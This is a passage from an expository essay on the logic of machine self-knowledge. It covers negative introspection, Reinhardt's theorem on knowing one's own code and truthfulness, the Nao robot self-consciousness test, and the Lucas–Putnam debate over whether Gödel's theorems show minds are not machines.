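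Let φ be "program p halts on input x". If p halts, PA proves φ, so φ appears. If p runs forever, φ is false and a truthful machine never prints it, so ¬Kφ appears. Waiting to see whether φ or ¬Kφ appears would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So a truthful machine that knows arithmetic lacks full negative introspection. There must be a program that never halts for which the machine does not know that the program halts, and does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

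For example, suppose a program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. If this program halts, our ideal machine will eventually find out. So "I do not know that it halts", said about the machine's whole list, is true exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the machine said this, anyone who trusted it could conclude that the conjecture, a famous open problem, is true.

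All three assumptions about the machine are needed. If we drop the assumption that what it knows is true, a machine can satisfy negative introspection trivially. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) mentions one that lists every formula, so there is nothing it does not know, but much of what it lists is false. If we drop arithmetic, a database of finitely many facts can answer "not stored" when asked about any other fact. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* uses databases as an example of negative introspection that looks harmless, then gives a version of the argument above for an agent whose only beliefs are the theorems of an undecidable logic. It concludes that negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board", which seems too strong, since its own databases are a counterexample. If we drop the requirement that a program can list the knowledge, nobody can carry out the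 method of waiting for the list.

The result mattered to game theorists, who had been assuming S5, often without noticing. Binmore and Shin, in *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory* (2011, first printed in 1992), questioned the common assumption that rational players can reproduce each other's reasoning. Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson then asked, in *Representing the Knowledge of Turing Machines* (1994), which laws of knowledge hold for a player that is a program. As Bacharach and Mongin summarise the answer in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory* (1994), the machine starts from some facts about the world and a formal theory of arithmetic, and its knowledge is a recursively enumerable set of propositions, closed under deduction and under a provability operator. The laws of S4 hold for this knowledge, but negative introspection fails, and the proof relies on Gödel's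 theorems about the arithmetical part.

S4 becomes inconsistent if the machine can form self-referential sentences about what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that S5 meets Löb's three conditions and also contains Kφ → φ for every φ, so with self-reference, Löb's theorem proves every φ. The paper presents this as an argument against S5, but it also applies to S4, which has positive introspection and factivity too. The argument requires "I know" to be a formula about code numbers, as □ is. If K is only a symbol placed in front of sentences, arithmetic does not automatically supply self-referential sentences about it.

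Self-reference also limits negative introspection. Another of Bolander's examples of an introspective belief is "I do not believe this very sentence". Call this sentence D, write B for "I believe that", and suppose that the agent believes D ↔ ¬BD and everything that follows from its beliefs. If it believes D, positive introspection makes it believe BD, while the equivalence makes it believe ¬BD. If it does not believe D, negative introspection makes it believe ¬BD, from which D follows, so it believes D after all. Such an agent therefore cannot be consistent and have both kinds of introspection about D. The argument does not depend on limits of time, memory or computability, so it applies even to agents that no program could imitate.

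### McCarthy's robot and the telephone number

In practice, a robot still needs to be able to find out that it does not know something. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, considered a robot that needs to check whether it knows a certain person's telephone number. If it does know the number, it can usually establish this by simple deduction. But to infer that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out, it has to infer that a sentence does not follow from its beliefs. That implies that its beliefs are consistent, which Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving from those beliefs alone.

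McCarthy's workaround uses a method of Gödel's. In 1940 Gödel showed that if set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. He did this without proving set theory itself consistent, by showing how to turn any interpretation that makes the old axioms true into one that makes the continuum hypothesis true as well. Logicians call this a proof of relative consistency. It means that if set theory is consistent, no one can refute the continuum hypothesis from its axioms.

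For telephone numbers the construction is much simpler. Suppose the robot's memory contains Anna's number and the fact that Ben has a telephone, but nothing that bears on what Ben's number is. If these beliefs are consistent, they are all true in some imaginable world. They would still be true if Ben's number were different in that world and everything else stayed the same, so they don't imply any particular number for Ben. The robot can follow this argument and conclude "if my beliefs are consistent, I do not know Ben's number". McCarthy thought that the cases of most interest to AI would avoid the complications Gödel faced with sets, and *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) used the idea to give a formal account of not knowing.

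To say "I do not know Ben's number" without qualification, the robot has to assume that its beliefs are consistent. The assumption seems reasonable, but the report depends on it. If the robot's memory contains a contradiction, then by ordinary logic every number for Ben follows from it.

Assuming consistency also doesn't settle every case. For a sound T, the report "I can never prove that I am inconsistent" does not follow from the consistency of T, Con(T). The report is equivalent to the claim that T together with Con(T) is consistent. If T could derive this claim from Con(T), the system consisting of T and Con(T) would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. T would then prove that T is inconsistent, which a sound T does not do. To make this report, a machine would need an assumption stronger than its own consistency.

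### Moore's older brother

McCarthy's robot concludes only that it lacks a piece of information. People often go further and draw a conclusion about the world from what they don't know. Robert Moore gave an example in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985). He believed that he had no older brother, though nobody had told him so and he had not collected evidence. He believed that if he had one he would know about it, and he knew of none.

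Moore called reasoning of this kind autoepistemic, meaning that it depends on one's own state of belief. In his logic an agent starts from some premises, and a complete set of beliefs E is acceptable if E contains exactly what follows from

- the premises,
- Bφ for every φ in E, and
- ¬Bφ for every φ not in E.

The definition thus gives the agent perfect introspection in both directions. (B is a symbol in front of sentences here, so the language does not supply D.)

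In the brother example, let the only premise be b → Bb, "if I have an older brother, I believe that I do". If E contained b, it would also contain Bb, but b does not follow from Bb and the premise, so nothing would support it. Hence b is not in E. By the definition, E then contains ¬Bb, which together with the premise gives ¬b, so the agent concludes that it has no older brother. If somebody now adds b to the premises, the agent has to withdraw ¬b. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic, unlike ordinary logic, where new premises never remove a conclusion. The agent's conclusion can also be wrong, for example if its parents never told it about a brother.

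Some premises allow more than one acceptable set of beliefs, and others allow none. Given Bp → p ("if I believe p, then p is true"), the agent can acceptably either believe p or not. Provability leaves no such choice, because by Löb's theorem a system that proves □p → p also proves p. Given ¬Bp → p ("if I don't believe p, then p is true"), no set of beliefs is acceptable. An agent that didn't believe p would have to conclude p, but an agent that did believe p would have nothing to derive it from.

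Moore's definition specifies which beliefs an ideal agent would have, but not how to compute them. To know that φ is not in E, one has to know that it does not follow from everything else in E. When premises use only "and", "or", "not", "if" and B, a program can always work this out. It has to consider the possible combinations of answers to "do I believe this?" and test what does and doesn't follow from each. Thirty such questions have over a billion combinations. In 1992 Georg Gottlob showed that deciding whether an acceptable set exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, this means the problem would probably remain hard even for a program that could instantly find out whether one formula of propositional logic follows from others. When premises can also use "for all" and "there is", no program can list the conclusions in every case. Moore's logic therefore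 doesn't avoid the earlier result, and a real system can use it only in restricted languages or with shortcuts that may go wrong.

### The robot that heard itself speak

In 2015 some robots became briefly famous for saying that they did not know something. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed a test of self-consciousness based on an old puzzle in which wise men learn something about themselves from one another's answers. In the test, three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills are harmless, and the other two make a robot unable to speak. Two robots get the pills that prevent speech, and the third, R3, gets a harmless one. A tester asks which pill each robot received and accepts an answer only with a proof.

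In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues first ran the test in a simulated world. They gave R3 formulas for the rules of the game, most importantly that a robot cannot speak after swallowing a dumbing pill. To answer the tester's question, a program searched for a proof that R3 knew, at the moment of speaking, that it had not swallowed a dumbing pill. The search failed because R3's premises did not settle the matter, and R3 displayed "I don't know". The program then received one more premise, in effect "I myself have just said 'I don't know'". When the tester repeated the query, the search succeeded, because R3 had spoken and a robot that had swallowed a dumbing pill could not have done so.

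The researchers also used three small humanoid Nao robots. They muted two of the robots and, instead of giving the robots pills, tapped sensors on their heads. All three failed to find a proof and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this to its premises, tried again and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

The first answer belongs in the top row of the table above, because it reported a failed search and nobody had shown that R3 could not know. The formal query concerns R3's knowledge at the moment it speaks, and the added premise concerns that same moment. By the paper's own logic, then, R3's second answer shows that "I don't know" was already false when R3 said it. The rule about dumbing pills covers any utterance, so "good morning" would have worked just as well, provided R3 recognised the voice as its own. In the simulation, the researchers supplied that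 recognition as a ready-made formula.

Bringsjord does not think any of these robots is self-conscious, because he believes that true self-consciousness requires felt experience, which a mere machine cannot have. He notes that some of his co-authors may disagree. He and his colleagues claim that the robots meet a test for part of the logical structure of self-consciousness, which is much less than the title of their paper suggests.

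An older argument suggests that even this kind of self-knowledge is not very special in a machine. Bryson (2009) remarked that almost anyone with a computer can make it say "I am conscious", and that a properly set up program can report exactly which instruction it is executing and what values it is using. She was writing about consciousness in general, before the pill test, and R3 did more than play back a fixed sentence, because its second answer depended on a proof. But her point about access to internal states applies to the Nao robots. A robot that could read its own volume setting would have known at once whether it was mute. The test is a puzzle only because the researchers withheld this information, which a program could easily have had, so the robot had to learn it by listening, as a person would.

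The added premise also has to be in the first person. In the logic that Bringsjord and colleagues used, a belief about "I" does not by itself yield the same belief about a named robot. If R3 learned only that "R3 has spoken", it could work out which pill R3 had received, but it would learn nothing about its own pill unless it also knew that it was R3.

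## Knowing which machine one is, or knowing that one is truthful

R3 could learn nothing about its own pill from "R3 has spoken" unless it knew that it was R3. Similarly, a machine that proves theorems may store the full text of its own program without knowing that this program lists exactly what the machine knows.

### A machine that cannot identify its own program

J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorems that minds are not machines. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first printed in 1967), Benacerraf rebuilt the argument in twenty steps and reached a different conclusion. The argument is in the first person, and "I" may be a human being or a machine.

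Suppose that I can prove only truths. Whatever follows logically from truths is true, so everything that follows from what I can prove is consistent. I have just proved this, so it is one of the things I can prove. Now suppose that there is a program W for which all of the following hold:

- I can prove that W lists the theorems of basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W lists follows from what I can prove.
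- W does in fact list everything that follows from what I can prove.

Since everything W lists is part of a consistent whole, I can prove that W never lists a contradiction. I have the text of W, so I can write this claim as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). By the last condition, W lists Con(W), so W is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But W lists only what follows from what I can prove, so what I can prove is also inconsistent, which contradicts my initial assumption.

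Lucas would say that the last condition fails, because I can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf replied that Gödel's theorems show only that the conditions cannot all hold, so I may still be a machine whose program is too complicated for me to identify. In *Satan stultified* (2003, first printed in 1968), Lucas accepted that his argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

I need to have W as a program, because a sealed box that only printed W's theorems would give me nothing from which to build Con(W). But I don't have to recognise W as myself, since the last condition only has to be true and I need not be able to prove it. So if somebody shows me an exact copy of myself along with its program, I cannot prove both that it does arithmetic and that I can prove everything it can. Benacerraf explained this to one person who concluded that psychology is impossible, though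 Benacerraf himself declined to take sides.

The argument uses "I can prove only truths" twice, first as a fact about me and then as something I can prove. We need exact laws for knowledge to separate these two uses.

### Arithmetic with a symbol for knowledge

In the 1980s William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro studied a language called epistemic arithmetic, which is the language of PA with the symbol K added. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* uses a simple version, with these laws for a machine's knowledge:

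- Logic: Kφ, for every logical truth φ.
- Distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- Arithmetic: Kφ, for every axiom φ of PA.
- Knowledge of the laws so far: Kφ, whenever φ is an instance of one of the laws above.
- Factivity: Kφ → φ.

Fuller versions add positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ.

Factivity comes last so that the machine does not automatically know it. The law describes the machine from outside, and it holds if everything on the machine's list is true. Knowledge of factivity is the further property

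K(Kφ → φ), for every φ,

which means that "if I know φ, then φ is true" is itself on the list. A machine that prints nothing at all is factive, because it prints nothing false, but it knows nothing, including that. A machine that prints exactly the consequences of PA is factive too, and it does not print Kφ → φ for every φ either.

The other property concerns the machine's program. Let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists, where the code of a sentence counts as a number. A machine knows that its code is e if

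K(Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e), for every φ.

The machine must know, of every sentence, that it knows the sentence exactly if program e lists it.

### Reinhardt's theorem

Reinhardt proved that no machine obeying these laws can know both its code and its factivity. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a short proof. Let e be the machine's code. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence φ that is true exactly when program e never lists it. The proof then goes as follows.

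1. φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e, a theorem of PA.
2. Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, because e is the machine's code.
3. Kφ ↔ ¬φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Kφ → φ, by factivity.
5. φ, because if φ were false, line 3 would give Kφ, and line 4 would then give φ.

Lines 3 and 5 show that φ is a truth the machine does not know. Anyone who has the machine's code and trusts the machine can work this out without contradiction. A contradiction arises when the machine can work it out too.

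6. K(φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e), because the machine knows arithmetic.
7. K(Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e), because it knows its code.
8. K(Kφ → φ), because it knows its factivity.
9. Kφ, because φ follows by logic from the three sentences known in lines 6 to 8.
10. ¬φ, from lines 3 and 9, which contradicts line 5.

Only line 8 uses knowledge of factivity, and only for one sentence. Without line 8, the argument shows only that there is a truth the machine misses.

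The machine doesn't even need to know all of line 2. Suppose it knows only that it knows everything program e lists. It can still conclude φ, because if φ were false, e would list φ, so the machine would know φ, and φ would be true. But if e is the machine's code, then e lists φ, which makes φ false. This is again Benacerraf's point that the machine can't know that it knows everything its copy knows, whether or not it recognises the copy as its own double.

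### Truthful machines that know one or the other

If a machine only has to know that it is truthful, we can let it print everything that follows from PA and the laws above, including factivity (Kφ → φ). Call these axioms Σ. The machine then prints factivity, but it is difficult to show that factivity is true. If Kφ means "Σ implies φ", then factivity is the claim that everything Σ implies is true, and Σ includes factivity itself.

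Shapiro found a way out of this circle, and Timothy Carlson later simplified his solution. We first read Kφ as "Σ implies φ, and φ is true". This makes factivity true automatically, and one can check that the other laws are true too. Every axiom in Σ is therefore true, and so is everything Σ implies. This makes the words "and φ is true" redundant, so Kφ just means "Σ implies φ".

Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it is a machine. Let φ(x) be a formula with a gap for a number, for instance "program x runs forever". The conjecture concerns

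K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e),

which means "I know that some program lists the numbers for which I know φ". If we put the K after ∃e instead, we get "there is a particular program of which I know that it lists them". One can likewise know that somebody took one's umbrella without knowing who.

In 2000 Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The earlier trick no longer works directly, because "and φ is true" brings in arithmetical truth, which no program can list. Carlson instead split K into many operators, each meaning "I know by time t", where the times are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. A statement known at one time can refer only to knowledge at earlier times, so one can confirm the statements stage by stage. He then showed that knowledge "collapses" at certain stages, meaning that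 a statement that refers only to times before one such stage is known at that stage if and only if it is known at the next. This lets one drop the times again.

The proof uses deep results about ordinals. Alexander (2015), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, gave an elementary proof of a weaker result, in which the machine need not have positive introspection or know the distribution law in full.

Carlson's machine also knows that it does not know every truth. Let φ(x) be "program x does not list its own code". If program e lists the numbers n for which the machine knows φ(n), then Kφ(e) is equivalent to ¬φ(e), and factivity implies that φ(e) is true and the machine doesn't know it. *A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) presents this as a version of Gödel's first theorem. Since Carlson's machine knows that such an e exists and that its knowledge is factive, it knows that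 there is a truth of this form that it does not know, but it can't say which one.

A machine that knows its exact code requires a different construction. For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms Σ(n) that contains PA, the laws of knowledge except factivity, the claim "my code is n", and the statement that the machine knows each of these. Given n, a program can list everything Σ(n) implies. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a number n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). If the machine knows exactly these consequences, then "my code is n" is true by the choice of n, and the other axioms are also true. The machine is therefore factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. But factivity isn't one of its axioms, and by Reinhardt's theorem we cannot add it while keeping the claim about the code.

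This machine can use its code, n, to work out a program that lists exactly those programs it will ever know to run forever. Carlson's machine knows only that such a program exists.

| Does the machine know that it is truthful? | What does it know about its code? | Can it be truthful? | What can it say about a truth it misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That it has one | Yes (Carlson) | "There is a truth I don't know", without being able to name it |
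| No | Exactly which it is | Yes (Alexander) | "If I am truthful, φ is a truth I don't know", for a definite sentence φ |
| Yes | Exactly which it is | No (Reinhardt) | |

Alexander's machine can write out φ and prove Kφ ↔ ¬φ. So it knows that it is either ignorant of φ or wrong about it, but it can't rule out being wrong.

### The paradox of the knower

Reinhardt's proof uses the code only to obtain a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this". If "I know" is itself a formula about code numbers, Gödel's method provides such a sentence without any mention of a program. Let D be a sentence for which

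D ↔ ¬K⌜D⌝.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the resulting paradox of the knower in 1960. If I know D, then D is true, so I do not know it. Therefore I do not know D. Since D is equivalent to my not knowing D, D is true. I have now proved D, so I know it after all.

The reasoning is the same as in lines 1 to 10. Epistemic arithmetic does not supply D, because its K is only a symbol. But a machine that knows its code can replace Kφ with ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, a statement about numbers, and so recover the troublesome sentence.

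Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, attributes both results to knowledge of factivity. Kaplan and Montague also assume it, and he considers their other assumptions practically impossible to deny. He also cites Richmond Thomason's 1980 result, which does not assume factivity itself. If belief is a formula about code numbers and obeys the usual laws of logic and positive introspection, then an agent that believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" for every φ believes everything.

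To avoid the paradox, Alexander restricts the rule that lets us infer Kφ from a proof of φ, allowing it only when the reasoner trusts every axiom used in the proof. Without a restriction, we could contradict ourselves. For instance, we may accept that PA is consistent and that someone who reasons only in PA does not know this. If we could put K in front of everything we accept, we would also have to say that this person does know it. With the restriction, if factivity is true of the reasoner but is not one of the axioms the reasoner trusts, the laws of S4 are consistent with arithmetic even when K is a formula about code numbers.

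One could object that knowledge is true by definition, so anyone who understands the word "know" knows that whatever they know is true. Alexander replies that a mathematician might accept the truth of her mathematics on empirical grounds while doubting that she can prove it mathematically. He also refuses to call his machine a mere believer, because we know that it never asserts a falsehood.

I think the risky claim depends on what K stands for. If Kφ means "I know φ" in the ordinary sense, then φ is true by definition, and the risky claim is that some particular program lists exactly what I know. If Kφ means "I will print φ", then a machine can learn its program without much philosophical difficulty, and the risky claim is that everything it prints is true. Reinhardt's theorem applies on both readings.

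### Handing a machine its own source code

Suppose engineers have built a truthful machine like Carlson's. It knows that whatever it knows is true and that some program lists its knowledge. The engineers then load the text of its program into its memory.

Giving the machine only the program's text causes no problem. The machine can study it like any other program, run it, and prove, for example, that it lists the axioms of PA. The engineers then want to add "this program lists exactly what you know". But the old program did not list that sentence, so once the machine knows it, the old program no longer lists everything the machine knows. The engineers have to write a new program that already contains the correct claim about itself, which Kleene's theorem lets them do.

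Let e be the code of the new program. If the engineers copy over everything the old machine knew about its own truthfulness, the new machine can go through lines 6 to 9 and will print φ, the sentence that is true only if e never lists it. Printing φ makes it false, so the new machine is no longer truthful. To prevent this, the engineers have to leave out the statement "if I know φ, then φ is true".

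A machine that knows its own code can express its own knowledge in arithmetic. If it also knows the laws of distribution and positive introspection, as Alexander's machine does, Löb's theorem applies to K, where Kψ means that the machine knows ψ. The machine can then know Kψ → ψ only if it already knows ψ. It can still know that if it knows 7 is prime, then 7 is prime, but it can't know the same about Goldbach's conjecture unless it has a proof of the conjecture. It also can't know that it doesn't know 0 = 1, which means it can't know that it is consistent.

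The old machine knew that it was consistent, because K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is an instance of factivity. This did not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, since the machine could not tell which arithmetical sentence expressed its consistency. Benacerraf made the same observation about a machine that does not know its program.

Aldini and colleagues, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, found a case in which a machine like Alexander's knows both its code and its factivity. In effect, they let e be the program that lists each number x for which the machine knows "program x lists x". Then "program e lists e" is equivalent to "I know that program e lists e". The machine knows this equivalence, so it knows that if it knows "program e lists e", that sentence is true.

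They conclude that a machine that knows which universal Turing machine it is also knows that its knowledge is factive. This overstates the result, which covers only one sentence. That sentence is a relative of Henkin's "I am provable", so by Löb's theorem the machine already knows it, and the result is only the trivial case that the theorem always allows.

### Machines that know other machines

The engineers can know both the machine's exact code and that it is truthful without paradox, because φ is about the machine's list, not theirs. Another machine can also know both, including an upgraded machine that replaced the original.

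Two truthful machines cannot each know the other's code and truthfulness. Suppose A and B do. Let φ be true exactly if A's program never lists φ. B can apply lines 1 to 5 to A, so B knows φ. A can run B's code until φ appears, so A knows that B knows φ. Since A also knows that B is truthful, A knows φ. But then A's program lists φ, so φ is false, which contradicts the assumption that B is truthful.

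A machine can therefore trust those below it in a hierarchy, but machines cannot trust one another in a circle. Alexander reports more general results from his dissertation, which concern infinitely many machines arranged in an order that a program can list and that has no endless descending chain. These machines can all know one another's exact codes, and their own, while each knows that those below it are truthful. Alternatively, each can know that it is truthful itself and know the truthfulness and exact codes of those below it. It then knows only that each of the remaining machines, including itself, has some code. If the order has an endless descending chain, neither arrangement is possible for machines that also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

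### Less than ideal machines

Unlike any real machine, the machines in these theorems know everything that follows from what they know, have unlimited time, and reason only with certainties.

Without logical closure, Reinhardt's theorem fails. Using Kleene's theorem, we can write a program e that lists exactly the sentences of the forms Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e and Kφ → φ. Sentences of the first form are true by construction. If some of the second form were false, there would be a shortest false one, Kφ → φ. Then φ would be on the list and false, so it would be a shorter false sentence of the second form, which is impossible. This machine is truthful and knows both its code and its truthfulness, but only because it never draws conclusions. Benacerraf did not assume that he knows everything that follows from what he knows, since some deductions may be too long for him to follow. But the deduction used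 in Reinhardt's theorem takes only a few lines, so only a machine that reasons very poorly would miss it.

A time limit removes the conflict only if it is too short for the machine to complete the derivation. Let D be the statement that program e does not list D within its first trillion steps. If the machine knows its code and knows that everything it lists in those steps is true, it can derive D in the same way as φ. If it derives and lists D within the trillion steps, D is false, which contradicts the assumption that everything it lists in those steps is true.

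Once the trillion steps are over, though, the machine can look at its record, which shows every sentence it has listed. There are finitely many, and it knows each of them. So it can know both its exact code and that everything it has listed so far is true. It cannot know in advance that everything it lists later will also be true.

A machine that knows either its code or its truthfulness can still gather evidence about the other. A machine that knows it is truthful could compare its output with that of program e a million times, find no difference, and conclude that e is probably its program. A machine that knows its code could observe that none of its checkable claims has ever turned out false, and conclude that it is probably truthful. As long as the machine doesn't count such conclusions as knowledge, line 7 or line 8 is missing and the contradiction does not arise. In a 1951 passage that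 Aldini and colleagues quote, Gödel similarly allowed that we might know with "empirical certainty" that a rule producing all our evident axioms is correct.

A version of the problem returns if the machine also asserts its probable conclusions. Suppose it asserts whatever it is at least 99 per cent sure of, and is certain of its code. Let φ now be true exactly if the machine never asserts φ. Given this equivalence, "if I assert φ, then φ is true" is equivalent to φ, so a coherent machine must be equally confident in both. If it is at least 99 per cent sure that it would be right about φ, it asserts φ, which makes φ false. To avoid that error, it must be less than 99 per cent sure that it would be right about φ. The argument does not limit how sure it can be that its weather reports are right.

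## Whether human minds escape the limit

Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent machine whose assertions include enough arithmetic and can be listed by a program. Some philosophers and physicists have argued that the theorems prove the human mind is not such a machine. If they are right, the limits described so far hold for machines but not for people.

### Lucas's argument

Ernest Nagel and James Newman published an argument of this kind in 1956. The best-known version, from Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), runs roughly as follows.

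1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions. Written out as rules and axioms, they make up a formal system T, and the machine can assert only T's theorems.
2. People can do arithmetic and, apart from slips, they are consistent. A machine that is a complete model of my mind must therefore also do arithmetic and be consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, T has a Gödel sentence G that the machine cannot assert.
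4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. I can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so I am not that machine.

The argument doesn't depend on which machine one starts with, so Lucas concluded that he was not a machine. Adding a random element would not help the machine, because that element could only select among steps the rules already allow.

Lucas argued that adding G to the machine's axioms does not defeat his argument, because it produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. He described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, first presents a definite machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. A single difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not the same, so he did not claim that minds are better overall.

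The mechanist could also automate Lucas's move. Let T₀ be the original system, let T₁ be T₀ with its Gödel sentence added, let T₂ be T₁ with the Gödel sentence of T₁ added, and so on. A program can list everything these systems prove. But the combined system also has a Gödel sentence, and Lucas thought a mind could always go one step further. One can add that sentence too, begin a second infinite series, then a third, and then combine infinitely many series. Each combination requires a correct description of all the systems so far, and these descriptions become increasingly hard to find. No program can list all the correct descriptions without including some incorrect ones. Lucas gave no reason to think a person could always find the next correct one.

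### Putnam's reply

In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an objection, directed at Nagel and Newman, to the claim that a person can see that G is true. He also put the objection to Lucas in conversation. Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional Con(T) → G, which T proves too. To conclude G, a person must also know that T is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not establish.

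Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, but Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example where nobody knows. His machine prints everything that follows from PA together with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. If the claim is false, PA can prove that the program halts, so the machine is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could tell whether the machine is consistent could therefore settle the hypothesis.

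Lucas might say that an ideal human mind could tell whether any given formal system is consistent. Such a mind could also tell whether any given program halts, which no machine can do. Anyone who starts by assuming the mind has this ability has therefore assumed what the argument was supposed to prove, that the mind can do something no machine can.

Lucas may need to judge only the one machine that supposedly matches him, but that is the hardest case. If I am the machine T, then I can't prove Con(T), because T can't. A mechanist would expect me to recognise the Gödel sentences of many simpler machines but not my own, so my success with PA doesn't count against mechanism.

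Lucas answered that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that people can use informal arguments from outside it. But if I am a machine, it produces my informal arguments too, and T already includes their conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that we can step outside PA to argue that it is consistent, but it isn't clear that we can step outside ourselves. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. That may be true, but a machine can make the same assumption, and assuming consistency doesn't make a person or a machine consistent.

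In later papers, Lucas argued that anyone who offers a machine as a model of a consistent mind has to vouch for the machine's consistency, and that he can then infer its Gödel sentence, G. But this gives Lucas information that the machine did not have. If we also tell the machine that it is consistent, it can prove G in one line. Lucas would object that adding this information makes it a different machine, whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself without an added part. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can also obtain and examine its own code without an added part. Lucas's belief that conscious reflection is different doesn't come from Gödel's theorem, and he acknowledged that here his thesis becomes more "conceptual analysis" than mathematical discovery.

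### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested that people may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to a sentence that such a machine fails to prove. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes. He argued that we withdraw one of the conflicting claims when we notice a contradiction, and that we are not willing to assert just anything.

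Lucas considered an inconsistent machine that avoids asserting contradictions by discarding the longer of any two conflicting proofs, much like the "consistency-minded" proofs that Smith described. He thought that a person who accepted a form of argument once and rejected it another time merely to avoid a contradiction would be irrational. He may be right, but people may be irrational in this way. An inconsistent machine also need not assert everything, because in paraconsistent logics a contradiction does not imply every statement.

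Turing had made a simpler point in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that the theorems restrict a machine we expect never to be wrong, but leave open how intelligent a machine may be if it is allowed to make mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and he thought it fair to let machines do the same.

Suppose, for example, that a machine begins by asserting of every program that it never halts. It then runs all the programs side by side and withdraws its assertion about any program that halts. Its position on each program is eventually right and stays right. A system is consistent exactly when a search for a contradiction in it never halts, so the machine asserts Con(T) for every consistent system T and never withdraws it. This doesn't contradict Gödel or Turing, because no program can list the assertions that the machine will never withdraw.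 At any moment some of its assertions may be wrong, and it has no general way of telling which.

Lucas discussed a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to contradictions. He replied that if the machine follows definite rules, we can apply Gödel's method to it as to any other. But the usual form of Gödel's method needs a list of statements that a program can print, and a machine that retracts statements may not provide one. A stronger form of the theorem covers such machines, but the true sentence that the machine misses is then more complicated than a claim that some program never halts, and it is less plausible that a person could simply see that it is true.

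In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing accepted that every particular machine must fail on some questions, but noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that finding a machine's failure is a "petty triumph" over that one machine, and that we cannot triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't have to beat them all at once, because a model of the mind must be some particular machine. That is a fair answer to the remark about triumphs, but it does not show that humans are free of similar limits.

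Sentences that look like human limits are easy to find. Whiteley, who called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), is remembered for one that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent or has said something false, but everyone else can assert it without difficulty.

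The computer scientist Daryl McCullough gave a more physical example in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). An experimenter asks a person questions that the person can answer only by pressing a "yes" or "no" button. One question is "Will you push the 'no' button?" Pressing either button gives the wrong answer, so a truthful person presses neither. The right answer is then "no", and the person knows this but cannot report it. In a second version, the buttons are replaced by probes in the person's brain, which light a "yes" or "no" lamp as soon as the person forms a belief about the answer. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' lamp light up?" A person who believes that it won't makes it light up, and a person who believes that it will lights the other lamp. So the person can't have a correct belief about the answer, however hard they think, although anyone watching the lamps can work it out.

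### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas in his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, which Koellner quotes at length. He distinguished objective mathematics (all mathematical truths) from subjective mathematics (everything people can in principle prove). His theorems show that no formal system with true axioms proves all of objective mathematics, but they don't rule out a formal system F that proves exactly what people can prove.

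Suppose there is such a system, and suppose that people can prove only truths. Then F is consistent, so Con(F) is true and F does not prove it. F does not prove the negation of Con(F) either, because the negation is false. But F proves everything that people can prove, so no human proof could ever settle whether F is consistent. At least one of the following must therefore be true:

- No formal system proves exactly what people can in principle prove, so the human mind surpasses every finite machine.
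- There are mathematical problems that people cannot solve even in principle.

Gödel called problems of the latter kind "absolutely unsolvable" and added that some of them would concern whole-number solutions of equations. He allowed that both alternatives might be true. He called the disjunction itself a "mathematically established fact".

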